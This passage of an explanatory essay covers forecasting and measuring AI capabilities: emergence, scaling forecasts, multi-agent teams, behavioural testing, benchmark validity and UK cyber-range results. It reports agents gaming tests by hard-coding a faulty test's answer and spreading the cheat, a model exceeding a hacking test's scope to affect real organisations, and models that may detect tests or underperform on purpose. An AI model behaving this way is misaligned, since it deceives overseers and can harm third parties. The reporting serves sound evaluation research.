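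| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds an average of three correct tokens but only 11 percentage points to the strict score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds half a token and 25 points. Someone who saw only the last column might think the skill had appeared suddenly, especially if the test was small. At a success rate of 0.1%, a 100-question test has about a 91% chance of recording no successes.

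Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on arithmetic. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved gradually with model size. When they kept the stricter marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. One rule requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model ranks the right option first. Under the second rule, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a rival 0.31 scores nothing, but a tiny improvement would earn it full marks. For one family of models, the sudden jumps in performance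 disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities themselves. The researchers could also create jumps by counting an image network as successful only if it recognised every handwritten digit in a set.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. But gradual improvement doesn't rule out such a whole. Wimsatt's oscillator is more than the sum of its parts, yet its frequency changes smoothly as you change the capacitor. Schaeffer and his co-authors are more careful in their paper, where they don't deny that language models can have emergent abilities and call only some of the reported ones mirages.

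Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists objected that the work didn't fully dispel emergence. One reply is that users often need the whole answer to be right. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4,237 + 5,487, which equals 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 may have only one token wrong, but it is out by 7,000, which is too large an error for accounting.

I think both sides are right, because they want the score for different purposes. Partial credit is better for forecasting, since it shows progress early. The strict score is better for deciding whether to use the model, and it really can go from useless to fairly good over a small range. In principle, one can forecast partial credit and convert it into the strict score, but the conversion magnifies errors. If a forecast of 0.95 per token could be off by 0.02 either way, the chance of a perfect ten-token answer could be anything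 from 48% to 74%. The formula is also only a rough guide, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit.

### Luck in training

Smoother scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two multiple-choice exams stayed near chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The same thing happened with a smoother score, the probability the model gave to the right option. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps.

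Some of the sudden gains in ability seen as models grow may come from luck in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained hundreds of copies with different random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The share that did well rose gradually with size, although networks with only one layer never succeeded. The two groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of exact answers.

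Developers usually train one model of each size, so they see only one result from each of these distributions. Suppose that the chance of a successful run is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. With one run at each size, there is a 54% chance that the results show a single jump from failure to success, and a 39% chance that some model fails although a smaller one succeeded. In either case, developers could not tell from these results that the chance of success had risen steadily.

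Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang examined two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. Averaging over so many models might explain this result, because it would smooth out jumps in individual models.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model, though in a rather artificial setup. They reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter model using 80 different seeds, then trained each copy further on news mixed with 10% exam questions. Some copies learned to give valid multiple-choice answers, while others scored near zero. A model three times as large learned the format consistently. Training hundreds of copies of a leading model would cost far too much, so it is unclear how much the choice of seed matters there.

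### What developers can forecast now

Forecasts of loss have become quite good. *Meta Models* (2026) reports a forecast for a large public training run called Marin, fixed in August 2026 using four smaller runs and the first 4% of the large one. Over the next 14 measurements, its average error was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for Marin's official formula, on a loss that had fallen to about 2.25. The run crashed when it was about 15% complete, so the forecast for the finished model remains untested.

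Very small models can help with such forecasts if researchers test enough training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that the formula for loss holds even for models with 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single graphics chip. Earlier researchers had thought such models unreliable. Tiny models are very sensitive to training settings such as the size of each step, and the team couldn't fit a reliable trend when they tried only 16 combinations of settings at each size. They got an accurate one with 256. They still warn that extrapolating compounds small errors.

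Particular abilities are harder to predict from small models. In 2023, OpenAI used models trained with a thousandth of the computation to forecast GPT-4's average success on a set of coding problems. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that models sometimes got worse at individual problems as they grew. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that loss predicts the average score over many tasks, and left individual tasks for future work.

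Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) then went through that paper's 46 tasks one by one in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores were erratic, showed no trend, jumped, or even fell as the loss improved. The trend could also depend on the set-up. Scores on a common-sense quiz followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another that used fewer answer choices.

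Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, did better by replacing a fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of public models. It predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. This is useful progress, but a method with a low average error can still be badly wrong on the one task that matters.

Researchers also use loss to link a model's size to its abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. The condition about data is essential, since Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do. And even if researchers know that the next model will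 reach a loss no earlier model has reached, they can't tell from that which abilities it will have.

These results mostly come from controlled experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that simple trends in accuracy often don't hold in realistic settings, where developers train models in many different ways. People outside the companies also lack basic data. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for estimates of training computation for 27 closed models and found none for 19, including every 2026 release in the sample.

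### When a team does better than one agent

Adding agents is another way to make a system larger. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task. They kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the computing budgets.

On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent. Agents that worked separately and then pooled their outputs did worst, at 17% compared with 57% for a single agent. According to the records, the teams did worse because they divided the work into unnecessary tasks. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team had one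 agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, and only the third task was necessary. Financial analysis divides more naturally, because several agents can search different sources at once.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a coordinator by a factor of 4.4. These figures measure extra work in the agents' records. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

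The study's statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations it had not seen but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it was much better at predicting which arrangement would win than how well it would do. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, so I wouldn't rely on the 45% threshold for current models. Someone with money to spare may also care more about what a larger budget buys than about how teams perform on a fixed one.

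When a team does win, it may be only because it made more attempts. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for coordination beyond this, using a game in which ten agents each guess a number and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 57. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, so they all move up to 6, which makes 60, and then they all move back down. They can win only if they guess different numbers from one another, for instance if seven guess 6 and three guess 5.

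One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error, Xₖ is the guess of agent k (relative to an equal share of the target), and I is the number of bits one quantity provides about another. If S is positive, the group's error provides more bits about its own next value than the sum of what each guess provides separately. The extra information is in the combination of the guesses, which is consistent with Aaronson's argument against Hoel.

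Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents and found signs of such joint information with all three sets of instructions. But the groups became stable and coordinated only when the instructions gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what the others might do. Even then, their success rate wasn't significantly higher. Joint information was associated with success only in groups whose members were also aligned with one another. Riedl doesn't claim that a group beats a single agent, which could win by repeatedly halving the range. In preliminary trials, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

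*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use tests of this kind before claiming emergence. This seems sensible, but a positive result shows only that the members' behaviour is connected in a certain way, and that connection can be harmful.

### How cheating spread among agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't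 finish. Typically, an agent that cheated wrote code that checked for the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. He traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents that didn't receive it cheated in 4 of 68. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

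The word "accepted" may have worked as permission, or agents may have learned from the record how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, although the code in the record was the same. So the label mattered, but most agents still cheated after the acceptance was reversed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway.

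The effect carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty. Of the agents that had started with an empty record, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% compared with 32%). The models' weights never changed, so the habit carried over mostly through the conversation.

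Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. He planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

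Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% instead of 30%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

Results also differed a great deal between models. Most of these figures are for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which accounted for about 80% of the agents. With another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, one accepted cheat raised cheating from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for Claude models in general, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

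Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread among agents that rarely cheat alone, but they don't show how often it spreads in ordinary use.

### Why testing one agent doesn't certify a team

Loss and average scores are relatively easy to forecast for much the same reason that gas pressure is. All three average over a huge number of small events, whose peculiarities mostly cancel. Single outcomes are harder to forecast because they can depend on one event that isn't averaged out. Whether a model passes a particular test can depend on one token or one random seed, and whether a team of agents cheats can depend on one early example.

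The 7% and the 94% in Vaid's experiments came from the same model. A test of one agent working alone would have been accurate about that agent but badly misleading about the team. The experiments measured what agents did rather than what they were able to do, but people who deploy a team need to know both. As with the ants on the double bridge, judging the group requires facts about what members leave in each other's path as well as facts about individual members.

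A tester can still learn a lot about how a team will behave by showing one agent the sort of thing its teammates might produce, though the tester has to think of it first. In many of Vaid's experiments, the "team" was a single live agent reading a record that he had planted.

Even a good measurement of how one agent responds may not be enough to forecast what a network will do. Suppose an agent starts to cheat after seeing one neighbour do it, and its five other neighbours then each copy it with probability q. On average, it produces 5q new cheaters. In this simple model, if q is 0.15, each wave of cheating is three quarters the size of the one before, and the cheating dies out. If q is 0.25, each wave is a quarter larger than the one before, and the tenth wave after the first is about nine times the original size. A test of 100 agents could easily fail to distinguish these two values of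 q.

The assembled system therefore needs its own tests, with the shared records, labels and instructions it will use. It needs new tests when any of these change, because a single sentence about accepted code made cheating common among agents that had not seen others cheat.

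## How far behavioural tests can show what a system can do

A developer who tests a finished system under realistic conditions still has to decide what the results show, because a system can pass a test without having the ability the test is named after, or fail it despite having that ability.

### Turing's proposal and Block's machine

Alan Turing made the classic case for judging a machine by its behaviour in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to argue about, so he replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

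He argued partly from consistency. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so we rely on what people say and do to conclude that they think. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote, imagines a lifelong pen-pal. If the letters alone would convince you that the writer had a mind, it would be arbitrary to change your conclusion just because the writer turned out to be a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this as a starting point that further evidence could overturn.

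In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up every reply. Its programmers list every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the conversation so far and outputs the next line. Block thought this machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that any cleverness in its replies would belong to the programmers.

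Nobody could build it. If the conversations are 100 words long and the vocabulary has 10,000 words, the number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

A string of 100 words takes less than a minute to say. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ such strings, and each further word multiplies that number by 10,000. Most of the 100-word strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10³⁰⁰ would remain, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

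Block's argument requires only that a machine could, in principle, work by looking up every reply. If such a machine could match an intelligent person reply for reply and still not be intelligent, then intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. This is a good objection to defining intelligence as the ability to pass the test. It is a much weaker objection to the more modest claim that good conversation is evidence of intelligence, because no machine we will ever meet works by looking up everything.

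The example also doesn't show that behavioural tests misjudge capability. Block's machine can hold any sensible conversation of up to 100 words. If you ask it to find the mistake in a short proof, it will. Its ability ends at word 101, and a tester could discover that limit without opening the machine.

A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can contain at most a tiny part of Block's table. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models memorise some of their training text word for word and also produce text that appears nowhere in it. So a tester can rule out that a model looks up every reply, but can't rule out that it looked up its reply to a particular question.

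### What "can" means

People often say that a model "can" do something without saying what they mean. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. This definition allows a model to have a capability it isn't using, just as a pianist still has the ability to play while asleep.

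A sample conversation in Turing's paper shows why the condition is necessary. The judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about 30 seconds the machine answers 105,621. The right answer is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later he explains that a machine playing this game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. Someone who marked that answer as a test of addition would underestimate what the machine can do.

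The word "reliably" rules out flukes. A program that prints random digits will sometimes print a correct sum, but nobody would say that it can add. How reliable a system has to be depends on the job. A translation program that gets one sentence in ten wrong may be good enough for a menu but not for a contract.

"Tried" is harder to apply, since it is unclear whether a language model tries to do anything. In practice, testers can use a set-up that directs the model to the task, including the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and perhaps some extra training. If p(s) is the success rate with set-up s, a simple way to express the model's capability on a task is

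C = the highest p(s) among all permitted set-ups

Elicitation is the search for set-ups that bring out the ability. No tester can try every set-up, so the best rate found so far is a lower limit on C, apart from luck in the sampling.

Changing only the prompt can make a large difference to how a model does on a test. In a 2025 version of Turing's game by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the prompt told it to play a particular sort of person. Without that instruction, the figure was 36%, so anyone who had tested only the plainer prompt would have concluded that the model loses the game.

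Added software can also affect test results. The consulting firm Booz Allen scored AI models on how far they got in attacking a test network, and gave Claude Mythos 80, Grok-4.5 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol 46. The Next Web reported that ranking's later loss in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. If so, the scores described the models together with the tools Booz Allen had first given them, and a buyer or an attacker with other tools would need a new ranking.

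But the permitted set-ups need a limit, because a prompt that contains the answer, or weeks of extra training on the task, would teach the model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. There is no sharp line between revealing and teaching. Someone worried about misuse should probably count any set-up a determined user could manage, while a shop that wants a chatbot can test only the prompts its customers will type.

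### Why one success outweighs many failures

Suppose a model attempts a task 300 times and always fails. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1%.

That may sound like proof that the model can't do the task. But if the rate is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

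1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

A tester would need to see about 58,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that 1,000 attempts would have at most a 5% chance of producing a success.

A rare success matters only if someone can recognise it. A computer can quickly check a password or a formal proof, so a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may be very useful, or very dangerous, if each attempt costs little. A patient who asks for a diagnosis 1,000 times gets conflicting answers and has no such way to tell which is right. Harding and Sharadin's requirement that a system succeed "reliably" would exclude a model with a 1% success rate, but it might well include a system that runs the model 1,000 times and checks each result.

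*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Phuong and colleagues ran repeated trials and found that the highest scores came from outputs the model was unlikely to produce. The model was able to solve the tasks, but a typical attempt would fail.

The calculation also applies only to the set-up tested. Three hundred failures with a badly worded prompt are weak evidence about how the system would perform with a good one. A single real success is enough to show that the system can sometimes do the task under those conditions, but it is difficult to make sure that the success was real.

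### False positives and false negatives

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst changed the test so that the questioner didn't know the answer, and found that Hans was usually right only if he could see a questioner who did. Those questioners unknowingly made a tiny movement when the taps reached the right number, which prompted Hans to stop. His remarkable ability was in reading people rather than in arithmetic.

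Tests of language models can contain cues of this sort. For example, the right option in a multiple-choice question might usually be the longest. Good tests include cases where the cue and the ability lead to different answers. Millière and Buckner describe a grammar test in which a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will choose "is", while one that has picked up the structure of the sentence will choose "are". Modern models do well on many such tests. Some have learned the rule from text in which the subject and verb were always next to each other, then applied it to sentences where many words came between them.

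Test questions can also produce false positives by leaking into a model's training text, even if the developers are careful. This probably happened with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues report that scores fell significantly on a new set of similar problems.

Tests can just as easily miss an ability that a system has. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters, so Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to a problem of perception. A tester could check this by giving the model the letters one at a time. A correct count would show that the model could already count when it made the mistake.

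A strict answer format can also hide an ability. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the tests they reviewed required structured output, such as a particular data format, which can itself be difficult for a model to produce. They recommend testing separately whether the model can produce the format, and allowing retries. Withholding a calculator or the ability to run code can turn a test of planning into a test of mental arithmetic.

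Cognitive scientists describe these mismatches with a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced for language. Performance is what a system is observed to do on a task, and competence is the underlying ability that may or may not explain it. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Success or failure on a task is evidence about competence only after the tester has considered what else could have produced the result.

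### When a small change breaks the skill

Critics of language models often point out that a model can solve a problem and then fail a slightly altered version. One example uses an old riddle in which a father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models gave this answer reliably, and some still gave it when the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead of the father.

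Grzankowski and colleagues call this line of criticism the robustness strategy and set it out in three steps:

1. If a model has some ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails one of those tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

They accept that failures can be informative, but deny that a failure shows a system lacks an ability until someone has ruled out other explanations. How much a failure should count depends on how often a system with the ability would also fail. Suppose you are initially 50% confident that a model can reason about family relationships, and you expect a model without this ability to fail an altered riddle 80% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, one failure should lower your confidence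 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. If the wording is so misleading that a model with the ability would fail 70% of the time, your confidence should fall only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8), or 47%.

People also fail in odd but predictable ways. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't there. Nobody concludes from these errors that people can't reason or remember. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the surgeon riddle may be a similar slip, in which a familiar question triggers a familiar answer too quickly.

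The comparison is a good reason not to treat one failure as decisive. It is a weaker defence of a model that fails most altered problems, since people who miss the Moses error usually see it once they slow down, and a model that could reason about the riddle ought to improve when given the same chance. A tester can check by asking the model to reread the question, or by giving it fifty new riddles instead of one.

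Those riddles are hard to choose. If a tester only changes the names in a well-known problem, a model might succeed by matching it to the original, but a heavily changed problem may require an additional skill. Grzankowski and colleagues think critics should explain how much novelty is enough, and note that people's scores also depend on how familiar a problem is.

It can also be hard to tell which failures count against a system. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it is unclear whether a system without that discomfort would lack beliefs or just have them in a less human way. This matters less for a task with a clear standard of success. A company that wants a model to sort insurance claims can count the ones it sorts wrongly, including those that are oddly worded, whatever the reason for the errors.

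### Whether tests measure what their names suggest

Companies and researchers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. A set of school mathematics problems may be a valid test of school mathematics but a poor test of "reasoning".

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new benchmarks of language models, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that qualified. Among their findings:

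- 78.2% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, the all-or-nothing rule that can make gradual progress look sudden.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.
- Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

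If one model answers 78 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 82, the standard error of the four-point difference is about 5.6 points, assuming the two scores vary independently. Luck could easily account for the second model's lead.

The choice of questions can also make test results misleading. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that high scores on AIME problems therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Researchers who reuse the exam as a benchmark to save time inherit this limitation, perhaps without noticing.

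Nearly every paper in the review had a weakness in at least one area. This doesn't mean that nearly every benchmark is misleading, since a paper can fail to justify a good test. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper, and the review left out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference. The finding is still a good reason to read a benchmark's questions before saying that it tests the ability named in its title.

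Bean and colleagues recommend remedies for most of these problems. Benchmark builders can keep some questions secret, generate new ones automatically, choose them at random from a defined range, report the uncertainty in the scores, and study the errors to see whether models fail for the intended reason. For GSM8K, they suggest accepting an expression such as 12 × 7 as an answer and having the scoring program calculate it, so that arithmetic slips don't lower a score meant to measure reasoning. Researchers can also look inside a model to see which method it uses.

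Scores also stop distinguishing between the best models once those models get nearly everything right. The transcripts can still differ, because one model may go straight to the right answer while another reaches it after a dozen false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that transcripts of these tests still contain information about how capable the models are. Comparing transcripts in pairs worked best. The useful information was spread through the beginning, middle and end, and in some subjects it was in the model's reasoning and tool use but not in its messages.

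### A worked case: the UK's network test

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the UK government, published results from its hardest hacking test so far. The test, called Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted way in.

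Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main results for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested:

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to build and secure the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

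The results are strong evidence that both models could find and carry out an attack on a fairly well-secured network without human help. Most of the usual explanations for a false positive don't apply. The models can't have memorised the solution, because the builders hadn't planned one. They had no answer format to exploit, and breaking into a network is a real task with a clear result, unlike answering a multiple-choice question about hacking.

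AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse such work. That was the right choice for measuring capability, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect public use. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version is therefore much less likely to help with an attack than the version AISI tested, though an attacker who keeps trying may need only one request to get through.

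The simulation also had no security team watching it, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Both made the task easier than attacking a similar real company. Running the test again without the mistake would show how much the head start mattered. The lack of defenders probably mattered more, since a security team would have many chances to notice a model that works for 15 hours and tries many things.

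If each run has the same chance of success, 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy imply a success rate of at least 78% on that network, with 95% confidence. The runs show that luck played little part in beating it, but they don't show how often the model would succeed against other companies.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. A dozen failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%, and the model might have done better with another set-up. Still, the failures make it very likely that the newer models are better at this, because all three models faced the same range.

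### What a system can do and what it is inclined to do

AISI measured whether the Astra models could break into a network when told to. Testers measure a capability like this by pushing the system as hard as they can, to see the best it can do. The result doesn't show whether a model is inclined to do harmful things that nobody asked for. To measure that, testers have to reproduce the conditions in which people will use the system, without pushing it.

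An earlier AISI test accidentally produced evidence about both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. One such run is enough to show that the model could do this. The 21% share is evidence of how inclined it was to do so, but only for tasks like this one, with its safeguards off and an instruction to attack a network.

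When developers judge how dangerous a model is, they have to combine evidence about what it can do with evidence about what it is inclined to do. If a model can't do something, it is safe in that respect whatever its inclinations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence to assess the risk from misalignment, meaning tendencies that conflict with what the developers intended. It argues first that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and separately that severe misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

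METR reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

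The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and none of the conclusions changed.

METR's reason for agreeing is also temporary, because limited capability protects people only until a more capable model arrives. The UK results show how quickly that can happen in hacking, where the strongest models went from hacking a weakly defended network to hacking a hardened one in under eight months. Once a model can do serious harm, the case for its safety has to rest on its inclinations and on safeguards, and METR found the evidence for those weakest.

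Another weakness of tests of inclination is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report and notes that it may be more common than the company believes. It affects some results much more than others. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. But a model that recognises a test might behave well only because it is being tested, or deliberately do worse than it could, as Turing imagined his machine doing in arithmetic.
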